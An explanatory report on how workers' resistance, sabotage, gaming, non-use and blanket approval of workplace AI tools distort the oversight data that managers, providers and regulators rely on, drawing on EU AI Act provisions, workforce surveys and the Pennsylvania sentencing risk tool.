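# How worker resistance and sabotage distort the human oversight of AI

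## What human oversight of workplace AI learns from workers

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people monitor a deployed AI system and correct, overrule or stop it. In workplaces, ordinary employees do much of this monitoring. A claims handler, nurse or programmer notices an AI tool's mistakes while using it. These workers' clicks, corrections, ratings and reports go to managers, and often to the company that built the system, who use them to decide whether to trust the tool with more work, retrain it or switch it off. But some workers ignore the tool, correct it carelessly or approve everything it produces, and a few want it to fail. Their behavior distorts the feedback, so managers and developers may think the AI is better or worse than it is.

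*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example of how far a worker's record of an AI error can reach. An AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist notices a false alarm and changes the report for that one patient. A clinical safety officer uses a dashboard to review the pattern emerging across many patients. A governance committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. People further from the scan depend more on what the radiologist chose to record. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and European law calls the company that built the system the provider.

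### Five streams of oversight data

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. A triage tool reads each file as it arrives and recommends either quick payment or a closer look by a specialist. A claims handler then accepts the recommendation or overrides it by choosing the other route and picking a reason from a menu. The insurer bought the tool from an outside provider, whose engineers retrain it from time to time on material that the insurer sends back.

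Oversight data is everything the handlers produce that tells others how the AI is doing. It reaches those others in five streams.

| Stream | Who produces it | Who reads it | What they decide from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The software, as handlers open the tool or pass it by | Operations managers; the provider's sales staff | Whether to renew, extend or drop the licence; whom to train |
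| Overrides | Handlers, one claim at a time | The insurer's quality team, then the provider's engineers | Whether to adjust the tool or bar it from some kinds of claim |
| Labels and ratings | Senior handlers who mark the right route on past claims; any handler who scores an output | The provider's engineers | What to train the next version on; what accuracy to report |
| Incident reports | Handlers and team leaders who notice a failure larger than one claim | The compliance officer, the provider, sometimes a regulator | Whether to suspend the tool |
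| Outcome records | Handlers who close files; customers, auditors and courts who reopen them | Internal audit, finance, senior management | Whether the tool has earned its place |

Usage logs cost almost nothing because they accumulate automatically. A manager can tell from them that a handler opened the recommendation, but not whether it influenced the handler's decision.

Overrides are more informative because each one records a person's judgment of a single output. But a quality team that uses override figures has to assume that handlers override the tool when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Handlers may instead override correct outputs or accept wrong ones.

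A label is the correct answer for a case, while a rating is only an opinion of the output. Engineers commonly treat labels as the truth when they score or train a model. Workers may also supply training material without thinking of themselves as labellers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that when people supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, developers can use the resulting interactions for further training.

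Incident reports are rare, and workers write them in words. A single report that a tool has been sending every flood claim from one district to quick payment can lead overseers to stop a system they would have left running based on thousands of logged clicks. A month with no reports is harder to interpret, because nothing may have gone wrong, or no one may have thought a problem worth the effort or risk of reporting.

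Outcome records come closest to an independent check, since customers and auditors contribute to them. They arrive late, often by months, and contain little about cases that nobody rechecked. For example, insurance customers may well complain when a claim is wrongly refused, but they seldom report being overpaid.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. The cues must reach the overseers, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. Workers' conduct most directly affects whether a cue arrives and what it means. The quality team gets no cue when a handler quietly works around the tool, and it can't distinguish an override made out of irritation from one made because the handler detected an error. Better dashboards help with neither problem, because both arise before the data reaches the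 screen.

### Tools that workers check and systems that manage workers

The triage tool makes recommendations about claims, and the handlers check it. Other workplace software assigns, measures, rewards or disciplines the workers themselves, and is usually called algorithmic management. Examples include the app that offers a driver the next trip, the warehouse system that times each pick, and the call-centre program that scores a conversation.

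Resistance damages oversight of checking tools and management systems differently. With a checking tool, the worker's response is treated as evidence about the AI's output, so a careless or hostile response misrepresents how well the AI performs. With a management system, the worker's behaviour is the input data. A driver who learns what the app counts, and acts to match, gives the system a distorted picture of the work. The software may then give the driver a wrong score with high confidence, and the manager who oversees it sees no sign of a problem. There may also be no overrides to count, since drivers and warehouse pickers often have no button to reject a score.

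One employer often runs both kinds on the same people. Suppose the insurer also tracks how many claims each handler closes per hour. Overriding the tool takes longer than accepting its output, so each override lowers the handler's hourly count. Handlers then have a reason to override less often, which leaves the quality team with less evidence about the tool for reasons unrelated to its performance. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets among the obstacles to effective oversight because they can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them. The problem grows if managers also track each handler's override rate. A decision meant as a judgement on the tool then also goes on the handler's own record, and handlers can be expected to choose with that in mind.

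### What the EU AI Act requires

European law turns much of this chain into legal duties. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, reserves its heavier obligations for systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles concern the people who oversee such systems and the data they generate.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the consolidated text of July 2026. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. In any particular situation, they must be free to disregard, override or reverse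 an output, or to decide not to use the system. A handler who refuses the tool's advice on a claim is therefore doing something the Act expects an overseer to be able to do, so refusal alone is not a sign of misconduct.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system in operation, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, even when staff use it as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The article also reflects the difference between checking a system and working under one by requiring employers to tell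 workers and their representatives beforehand if those workers "will be subject to" a high-risk system.

The European Commission's *Article 72* text requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and allows this data to come from deployers. A provider can therefore rely partly on claims handlers' clicks as legal evidence that its system still meets the rules. None of the three articles requires anyone to test whether those clicks reflect honest and careful judgement.

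The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. Those articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, explains that the delay was partly due to late technical standards. Article 72 was not postponed and keeps the general date of 2 August 2026, but it has little effect yet because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only on the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should plan their monitoring.

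Systems on the market before the new dates come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require deployers to staff their oversight in any particular way, and it may never do so for a tool like the insurer's. Annex III lists software that monitors and evaluates workers. For insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, which does not obviously include a tool that sorts household claims.

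### Resistance, sabotage and the words for what lies between

Worker resistance covers any conduct by which workers avoid, limit or oppose a system at work, openly or covertly, with or without good reason. A handler who distrusts the triage tool with good reason, because it keeps missing a known fraud ring, is resisting it and is also the insurer's best source of information.

Sabotage is a narrow form of resistance, meant to make the system fail or look worse than it is. A handler commits sabotage if she overrides recommendations she knows are right in the hope that management will scrap the tool, but not if she overrides them because she misjudges the claims. Both cases leave identical entries in the log because they differ only in her intention, which none of the five streams records.

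Gaming means acting to improve a measured number without doing what the number is meant to measure. A claims handler whose bonus depends on "AI engagement" might open the tool on every claim and read nothing. This handler objects only to the target, not to the AI, but makes the tool look more popular than it is. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure loses its value once people have a stake in it. Non-use means leaving the tool unopened, or opening it without letting it affect the decision.

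An override is a worker's recorded decision to reject or change an AI output. Most overrides are presumably a routine part of the job. The use of overrides counts as resistance only when workers override for reasons other than the merits of the case, or when they see an error and deliberately don't override it.

Blanket approval, accepting outputs without checking them, is the hardest of these for managers to detect. It can come from protest, pressure, fatigue or trust. Mitchell and colleagues describe fatigue among users of AI agents, who get so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Pressure led to blanket approval in Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records. According to the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making*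 (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the scheme's debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets favoured volume over accuracy. The briefing concludes that oversight needs people with "fitting intentions" as well as the power to intervene. Robodebt suggests that resistance is not always the main threat to oversight, since compliant employees did the damage and widespread refusals would have alerted the agency to a real problem.

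Workers held back effort long before workplace software existed. The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, called the practice soldiering and thought its most serious form came from workmen's careful study of their own best interests. He had overheard a twelve-year-old golf caddy explain to an eager newcomer why it was foolish to hurry on hourly pay. Taylor wanted accurate records of each man's output, with higher wages for those who improved and dismissal for those who fell short. Some three decades later, the sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in an American machine shop and found the same calculation under piece rates. On well-paid jobs the men stopped at an informal ceiling, fearing that management would cut the rate if they produced more, and on badly paid jobs they barely tried. In both accounts, workers misled management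 about how fast people could work. Nobody in Roy's shop judged a drill by how hard its operator was trying, but the insurer does something very close to that when it treats its handlers' clicks as a measure of the triage tool. If the provider trains the next version on those clicks, the handlers' effort, or lack of it, will also affect how that version behaves.

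## How many workers resist AI, and why

Surveys published since 2025 put the share of workers who resist AI at between a quarter and nearly nine in ten. The range is wide mainly because survey companies count different things as resistance. Some count anyone who did a task by hand in the past month, and others count people who prefer a different AI tool to the one their employer bought. Managers who rely on override logs and incident reports need a narrower count, of workers who deliberately give a false picture of the AI. The best available figure is a rough guess of about one in ten.

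### What Writer counts as sabotage

The most quoted figures come from Writer, which sells AI agents and an AI platform to large companies. Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 800 employees and 800 senior executives in the United States in December 2024. In Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), 31% of the employees said they were sabotaging their company's strategy for generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code on request). All the employees surveyed already used generative AI and worked in office departments such as finance, sales or customer support. The survey therefore excluded people who had refused AI altogether, as well as clinical and warehouse staff.

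A second survey ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in several countries. Writer (2026) reported that 29% of the employees admitted to sabotage, compared with 44% of those in Gen Z (born from the late 1990s onwards).

Most of these people had not tried to make an AI system fail. The table below gives Writer's breakdown of the 2025 answers, with a right-hand column added to show how each kind of conduct would affect oversight data.

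| What employees admitted to | Share | Likely effect on oversight data |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Work goes missing from the usage logs |
| Using AI tools that the employer does not permit | 20% | The same |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | An incident report never arrives |
| Tampering with performance metrics to make AI seem to underperform, producing poor output on purpose, refusing AI tools or outputs, or refusing AI training | "1 out of 10" | False evidence against the AI, or gaps in the logs |

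The two most common admissions concern the use of AI tools that the employer has not approved and usually cannot log. This can leak company secrets, but the employees who do it may well be enthusiastic about AI. In the same survey, 35% of employees were paying for AI tools themselves because their employer did not provide the ones they wanted. Fortune (2026) quotes Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at the Futurum Group, who thinks such employees are making up for weak official tools and unclear rules.

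Personal AI tools are also common at work. According to Dynamic Business, the advisory firm Gartner found in early 2026 that 88% of employees with access to company AI also used personal AI tools for business tasks, and that they did so to save time. In Australia, Gartner (2026) found that 86% of employees whose jobs were expected to involve AI did the same. Some employers allow this. If none did, Writer's definition would count more than 85% of both groups as saboteurs.

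Writer's other results also suggest that few of the employees it counts as saboteurs are hostile to AI. Ninety per cent of employees said they were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI. Since 31% were counted as saboteurs, at least 21% must have been both, which is two thirds of the saboteurs. If the 31% includes everyone who admitted to at least one item in the table, at most 4% of employees were counted as saboteurs without having put company information into an unapproved tool.

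Only two of the items, tampering with metrics and producing poor output on purpose, fit the narrow meaning of sabotage. Writer's phrase "1 out of 10" is ambiguous. If a tenth of workers admitted to each kind of conduct in the last row, then between 10% and 20% did deliberate damage, depending on how many did both. If a tenth admitted to at least one of the four, the figure is below 10%, because some of them only refused a tool or a training course. About 10% is a reasonable middle estimate, a third of the headline figure. Writer's 2026 announcement gives examples of sabotage without a percentage for each. If the mix had stayed the same, about 9% of employees in that survey would have done deliberate damage.

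The 16% who kept quiet about a security leak may be a bigger problem for overseers, because one missing incident report can matter more than many careless clicks. Those employees may not have been hostile to AI.

The two surveys can't show whether sabotage is becoming more or less common. A gap of two percentage points is within sampling error for groups of this size, and the first survey covered only the United States. Writer also describes the second sample inconsistently. Its press release lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany, but the download page for Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) adds Australia and leaves out Ireland and the Benelux countries. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares the 44% for Gen Z with 41% a year earlier, but the 41% in Writer's main findings covers both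 Gen Z and millennials.

Writer also has a commercial interest in how executives interpret these numbers. In its 2026 survey, 76% of executives called employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future. In the announcement of that result, Writer recommends an AI platform with "full IT supervision and control", the kind of product it sells.

### Broader counts of resistance

Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, surveyed 1,005 employed American workers in June 2026. It reports that half of them are resisting AI tools, but this half includes everyone who described themselves as "wait-and-see". Waiting to see whether a tool works is ordinary prudence. The most common first response to a new AI tool was to try it while keeping the old way of working, which 36% said they did. Only 15% said they avoided a new tool unless they had to use it. Lichtenberg (2026),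 in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, nevertheless describes the whole half as "actively resisting".

The survey is more useful for comparing groups. The resisting half included 57% of workers without management duties, compared with 36% of managers. The people who check AI outputs all day are therefore probably warier of AI than the managers who read the resulting figures.

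The highest estimate of how many workers resist AI comes from a survey of 3,750 executives and workers at large organisations by WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use their other applications. According to HRreview's *Workers 'ignore AI tools and stick with manual tasks' despite heavy investment*, 54% had bypassed AI tools at least once in the past month and a further 33% had not used them at all. Fortune (2026) combined the two groups and described roughly eight in ten workers as avoiding or actively rejecting AI. The two groups add up to 87%, but the total counts someone who once wrote an email without AI the same as someone who did not use AI at all.

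Omni Calculator (2026), an online calculator company, reported a narrower result, that 26% of 918 employed American adults admitted to avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team. The secrecy matters because a team leader can take someone's dislike of a tool into account when reading the usage figures only if they know about it.

Some skilled AI users also avoid AI on purpose. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 43% of advanced users, whom the report calls Frontier Professionals, said they intentionally did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of other workers. A usage log would record this as non-use, although these may be the people best able to catch the AI's mistakes.

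The highest rate of refusal comes from a South Korean call centre. Lee (2026), in *일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요* (roughly, "I pretend I can't use AI"), describes a Korean research institute's December 2025 report on a survey of 169 union members at the customer centre of the National Health Insurance Service. Of these, 78.1% said they tended to refuse the company's demands to use AI, and 88.8% expected AI to eliminate their jobs. A survey of one union at one employer can't support an estimate for workers in general, but it suggests that refusal can be normal within a workplace. If managers at such a call centre judged the AI by its willing users, they would be relying on about a fifth of those surveyed, who may well differ from the rest.

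### Excited workers and rushed rollouts

Other evidence suggests that employers exaggerate the problem. Gartner (2025) reported in December that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work, and it disputed the common belief among executives that worker resistance explains disappointing results. It blamed executives for introducing AI too quickly, without thinking enough about the effects on staff. In a July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, it also found that 37% did not use AI available to them because their co-workers were not using it. If that is right, many workers who don't use AI are following their co-workers and have little objection to it.

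Gartner sells advice to human resources departments, and one of its complaints was that companies leave those departments out of AI decisions. Many employees could also be resisting AI even if Gartner's finding is correct. About a third did not say they were excited, and a person who is excited about AI in general can still refuse a particular tool that gets her cases wrong.

Gartner has since become more worried about resistance. In a report that Lee covered in December 2026, it predicted that employee resistance would prevent companies from properly recovering about half of their AI spending by 2028. Gartner describes three forms of "AI sabotage". Some workers pretend to go along with AI, or to be bad at using it, while they carry on as before. Others secretly use unapproved tools. Still others distort their instructions to the AI or withhold data it needs, to make the results poor. Like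 Writer, Gartner puts people who want more AI in the same category as people who want it to fail. Deliberately bad instructions would do the most harm to oversight, because anyone reading the output later would blame the AI.

### What self-reports can establish

Surveys like these are decent evidence that a kind of conduct exists, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. If around 80 of the 800 employees Writer surveyed said they had tampered with metrics or done something similar, some of them probably had.

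One reason is sampling. According to Fortune (2026), Gallup's quarterly workforce survey draws a random sample from a probability-based panel. In February 2026 it reached 23,717 employed American adults, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Writer describes its 2025 survey respondents only as "a diverse group" of knowledge workers, so no one can calculate how far they differ from the workforce.

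Careless survey answers are especially misleading when the conduct is rare. Suppose 5% of respondents click at random through a list of yes-or-no questions. Half of them will admit to tampering, which adds 2.5 points to the result. That hardly matters if the result is 65%, but if it is 10%, random answers could account for a quarter of it.

But fear can lead workers to underreport sabotage. In Writer's 2026 survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who could not or would not use AI. Workers who know this have good reason to deny sabotage, even in a survey that promises anonymity. Software Finder found that 24% of workers would feel uncomfortable merely telling their manager that they would rather not use a new AI tool.

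Some resisters may not think of their conduct as resistance. Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, quotes the leadership consultant Aram Arslanian, who considers passive resistance one of the most damaging forms and the easiest to miss. Employees appear to comply and accept feedback but continue to undermine the project. Surveys and usage logs probably won't identify them.

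Even if workers answer honestly, asking whether they have tampered shows little about the damage. A handler who entered one false override last year would answer yes, and so would one who enters ten a day, but only the second would noticeably change what the insurer believes about its triage tool. To measure that effect, the insurer would have to compare handlers' recorded decisions with the right answers on the same claims.

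### Why workers resist

Motives matter for oversight because they affect what an employer can learn from a refusal. A handler who overrides the triage tool because she expects it to replace her may give the insurer no evidence about whether the tool was right.

*Moving beyond conventional resistance and resistors* (Cieslak and Valor, 2025) reviews 63 papers on employee resistance to digital technology and argues that workers often resist because a technology threatens something they value, such as their job prospects, professional identity, autonomy or relationships with colleagues. *When workplace technology feels like a threat, not a shortcut* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises the review's four routes to resistance as burdening, diminishing, disempowering and isolating. The framework organises earlier findings and does not predict what an individual employee will do.

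Burdening means that a tool adds work before it saves any. Staff may have to enter the same information into an old and a new system while still meeting their usual targets. Gartner (2025) found in a July 2025 survey that 38% of employees had needed to create new processes because of technology, and 41% had needed to work around formal ones. Among self-described saboteurs surveyed by Writer in 2025, 24% said AI was adding to their workload. Workers who are short of time because of this extra work may skip the checks and explanations that overseers depend on, without meaning to mislead anyone.

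The second route, diminishing, is the fear that one's skill, role or status will lose value. It was the most common motive in Writer's 2025 survey, where 33% of the saboteurs said AI diminished their value or creativity and 28% did not want it to take over their job. In 2026 the most common motive was fear of losing their job, at 30% (Angelo, 2026, *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*). Omni Calculator found that workers' top reason for limiting their use of AI was pride in their own work (39%), ahead of distrust of its accuracy (33%).

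Workers can have this fear even when they find AI useful. Lee also describes a Korean union survey of 1,078 games workers, in which 80.3% said AI had made their work more efficient and 77.3% felt less secure in their jobs because of it, so at least 57% must have said both. A worker can fear a tool because it works well, and a poor rating from that worker would be a bad guide to the tool's quality.

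AI can also disempower workers by reducing their control over their work. Under algorithmic management, for example, employees may not know what data the software uses or how to challenge a mistake. Evidence on this comes from employer reviews that workers post on Glassdoor. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports Glassdoor's finding that 53% of the reviews mentioning AI in 2026 were negative, whereas 81% had been positive in 2019. Replacement was the most frequent complaint, at 20%. Another 14% objected to having AI tools forced on them, and 10% to AI in worker communications or surveillance. Reviewers wrote these comments without being given a list of answers, but people who post reviews are not a random sample of workers.

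Insurance claims adjusters were among the most hostile, at 98% negative. Merchant argues that feelings about AI at work depend largely on power. Executives can decide when to use it and are seldom disciplined for its errors, whereas accountants, customer service staff and IT workers must answer for the work they produce with it. The hypothetical insurer treats adjusters' clicks as evidence about its triage tool, but adjusters have some of the strongest complaints about AI, and those complaints may be partly about who takes the blame.

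Isolation here means losing contact with colleagues when software changes the routines of a job. Writer's 2025 survey didn't include it in the list of motives, so the results can't show how often it is one.

Many workers also resist AI because they think the tool is bad. In the Software Finder survey, distrust of the tool's outputs was the main barrier for 24% of hesitant workers, ahead of attachment to existing workflows (19%) and fear of replacement (18%). Among the saboteurs in Writer's 2025 survey, 28% complained of low-quality tools, 28% of security problems and 20% of bias or unethical AI. An overseer should want to hear all of these complaints, but an employer that treats them as sabotage may fail to investigate them.

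The rankings of motives could easily change with a different sample or form of question. Writer asked, "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" of only about 250 people, 31% of its 800 employees surveyed. Even in a random sample of that size, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to six points, more than the gap between the top reason and the next three. In Software Finder's survey, only 18% of hesitant workers chose replacement as their main concern, but 45% of all respondents said that fear of becoming replaceable had made them less willing to use AI.

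Feeling threatened is also different from acting on it. *Employee digital attitudes* (Zhang et al., 2025), a review of research on how employees regard workplace technology, treats attitudes, intentions and job outcomes as separate things that a worker's organisation can influence. Most of the survey evidence here covers attitudes and what people say they do.

Economic data gives workers' fears some support. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo compared wages across 321 American occupations. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to less exposed ones, but there was no statistically significant effect on employment. Lichtenberg suggests that smaller paychecks may explain the revolt against AI, but the comparison didn't measure what workers do with the AI. A direct test would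 be to ask employees how secure they feel, then check whether the anxious ones reject more correct outputs, or let more wrong ones through, than colleagues handling similar cases.

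## Ignoring the tool

A worker who never reads an AI tool's output leaves little evidence of having ignored it. Suppose the insurer's triage tool recommends quick payment for a burst-pipe claim. The handler never looks at the recommendation and decides from the photographs and the repair bill, as she did before the insurer bought the tool. The software logs an acceptance if her choice matches the recommendation and an override if it doesn't. Either way, the file shows a human decision made with AI support. The quality team may credit the tool if the decision turns out well, or blame it if an auditor later finds fraud, even though the tool had no effect on the decision.

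Acceptance figures can be high even when a handler never looks at the tool. If she and the tool each choose the right route on 90% of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of claims (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). The log will record these agreements as accepted recommendations, which a manager could easily mistake for trust. Her clicks are a better test of the tool's accuracy than those of a colleague who reads the recommendation first and may be swayed by it. But they don't show whether the tool helps anyone, and the quality team can't tell the two handlers apart.

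Ignoring a good tool can also make it look nearly worthless. Suppose handlers misroute 12% of claims when they work alone, and would misroute only 7% if they read the tool's advice. If they read it on a random fifth of claims, the overall rate falls to 11%. The insurer sees an improvement of one percentage point from a tool that could deliver five, and may cancel it.

### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

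Pennsylvania's criminal courts offer a detailed example of non-use, although the tool is a simple points scale, much cruder than current AI. In 2010, state lawmakers ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a tool that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. They wanted to curb a rising prison population by identifying people whom judges could safely punish without prison, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The Commission approved the tool in 2019 by seven votes to two, and it took effect in July 2020.

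The Commission built the scale from the records of 131,055 offenders sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* lists its factors as age, gender, the number and type of earlier convictions, the current offence, multiple current convictions and any juvenile record. Defendants are given points for each factor. For age, those under 21 get five points and those over 49 get none. The total ranges from 0 to 18 and determines whether the defendant is placed in the low, typical or high risk group.

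The judge sees neither the total nor the group. A small box on the sentencing form shows "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge seek more information, typically a pre-sentence investigation report on the defendant's background. The Commission expected these reports to help judges identify candidates for alternative sentences. The tool could therefore affect the outcome only if a judge noticed the box, ordered a report they would not otherwise have ordered, and chose a different sentence because of what it contained.

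For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people, including judges, probation officers and Commission staff, to learn how judges used the tool. Of the 86 judges she approached, 15 from five counties agreed to talk. Almost none of the judges used the tool. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report.

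Most often, the judges ignored the tool because they found it useless. Some already ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half thought the reports themselves were unhelpful. In many counties, including the two most populous, the reports contained information that judges could get by talking to the defendant.

Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The Commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. A judge who has never heard of a tool is hardly resisting it, but the effect on the record is the same as if they were.

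Pruss argues that judges ignored the tool mainly for organisational reasons. She points to each county's customs about reports, the changes the Commission made to the tool under years of pressure, and the poor flow of information to judges. Her best evidence against the usual explanation, that people distrust algorithms, is that enthusiasts ignored the tool too. Four of the judges were vocal advocates of other risk assessments, but only one of the four regularly consulted this tool. A self-described "cheerleader" for such tools preferred the more detailed assessment the county already used. About half the judges worried that a formula would leave out the defendant's humanity, and others feared racial bias, but these concerns usually came up only when Pruss asked further questions.

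This is a convincing account of why these judges left the box unread, but distrust had already shaped the tool before it reached them. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes a decade of public hearings in which critics objected to racial bias, gender discrimination and unfair procedure. By July 2019 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing was on its fifth published proposal (*Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument*, 2019). It had removed the most controversial features one at a time, including the display of risk scores. The final tool was less objectionable but gave judges little they could use. Judges may also find it easier to call a tool useless than to say that it threatens them. Nine of the 15 volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, though none of the nine thought this applied to them.

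The sample was small, at fifteen volunteers, and Pruss discloses that she has taken part in campaigns against this kind of technology. She thinks the judges who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than most, so actual use may have been even lower. Some judges gave their ignorance of the tool as a reason for declining an interview, which supports her view.

The Commission's own initial analysis also supports her conclusion. It found that the tool changed neither how often judges ordered reports nor the sentences they gave. The Commission had no obvious reason to want that result. The interviews make it very unlikely that judges read the box every time and had already planned to do what it suggested, a possibility the Commission's figures alone could not rule out.

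Auditors missed the problem before the launch. In 2019 the Commission asked researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to audit the tool's validity, accuracy and fairness. On their advice, it raised the threshold for the high-risk group and dropped a separate scale for violent crime that produced too many false alarms. But the auditors also projected that counties would become more consistent in how often they ordered reports, and they assumed that every judge would follow the tool. Pruss notes that the auditors did not consult the people affected or consider how judges would use their discretion.

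State rules require the Commission to analyse the tool's impact after the first year of use and to revalidate it every three years. The impact analysis can show whether judges are using the tool, because it looks at what courts did. A revalidation would not show this if it only tested whether the scores still predict reconviction, since the scores can be accurate even if no judge reads them.

### Foot-dragging, bad data and hidden discretion

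Pennsylvania's judges had little to fear from the tool, because nobody was using it to monitor them. Workers who do feel watched may do more than ignore a system. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court that had adopted predictive software. Staff in both places resented the software because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. They resisted through foot-dragging (going slow or doing the minimum) and data obfuscation, which Pruss describes as manipulating a system's data to make it useless.

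Obfuscation is harder for an overseer to deal with than foot-dragging. Foot-dragging tends to leave gaps that a manager can find, such as missing logins and late entries. Obfuscation fills those gaps with records that look normal. For example, if police officers deliberately log their patrols in vague terms, an analyst who sees a forecast fail can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the officers never went to the area.

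Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools shift people's discretion to parts of the organisation where it is less visible and less accountable, rather than removing it. Pruss found an instance in Pennsylvania, where some counties include a second, more detailed risk assessment in their pre-sentence reports. Judges told her that probation officers have enormous freedom in writing these reports, and in one county the officers recommend a specific sentence. An overseer who studied only how judges respond to the risk tool would miss the officers' influence. The insurer could face the same problem if handlers ignored the triage tool while the clerks who summarise claims for the tool learned to word their summaries to get the route they wanted.

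Managers can easily mistake installation for use. Christin had earlier compared criminal courts with newsrooms, where editors had software installed on every employee's computer to count each article's readers. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), some writers avoided the software on principle, and many judges and prosecutors did not use their risk tools. A count of installed copies would have included those writers as users. In *Algorithms in practice*, her paper on this fieldwork, Christin calls the gap between the intended and actual effects of such software "decoupling".

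Scepticism does not always lead to refusal, and it may be well founded. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’*, studied British police organisations that were helping to design and test predictive software. Many officers knew in detail about the errors and biases in the data behind the predictions, so they doubted the results, but only a few were reluctant to use the software. An overseer who asked those few why could have learned about a real fault.

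### Feedback from the easy cases only

Many workers use a tool on some cases and ignore it on others. Overseers then receive feedback only on the cases workers chose, which are a fair sample only if the choice was unrelated to how well the tool performs. Workers have good reasons to choose in ways that bias the sample. They may save a tool they distrust for cases where a mistake would be obvious, or use it only when they are stuck.

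Suppose that 8,000 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims are easy and 2,000 are hard, and that the tool is wrong on 4% of the easy claims and 30% of the hard ones. If handlers can choose whether to open the tool, the error rate that the quality team sees depends heavily on which claims they open it for, even if they catch and record every mistake it makes on those claims.

| Claims on which handlers open the tool | Claims with feedback | Errors recorded | Error rate the quality team sees |
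|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 920 | 9.2% |
| Easy ones only | 8,000 | 320 | 4% |
| Hard ones only | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

If handlers consult the tool only on easy claims, the team will believe the tool makes fewer than half as many mistakes as it would across the whole workload. Collecting more feedback won't help, because a year of easy claims would give the team 96,000 records and a very precise estimate of the error rate on easy claims alone. If the insurer then required handlers to follow the tool on every claim, it would get 600 errors a month on hard claims, with no warning of them in its records.

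Even a little feedback on hard claims could improve the team's estimate. If handlers opened the tool on 200 typical hard claims, they would find about 60 errors. The team could then weight the error rates for easy and hard claims by each group's share of all claims to recover the true figure of 9.2%. This works only if the insurer's records show which claims were hard and if the 200 are typical. Handlers might instead open the tool only on the hard claims where they expected it to be right. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself in ways that the rest of the record does not explain. Reweighting the insurer's existing records could not reliably correct for this.

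*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews in four large American criminal courts, found that judges selectively invoked risk scores at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. If judges mention a score mainly when it supports what they have already decided, hearing transcripts will overstate how often judges and scores agree. The distortion may also vary with the defendant's race, since judges in Kentucky and Virginia treated Black defendants more harshly than others with similar risk assessments.

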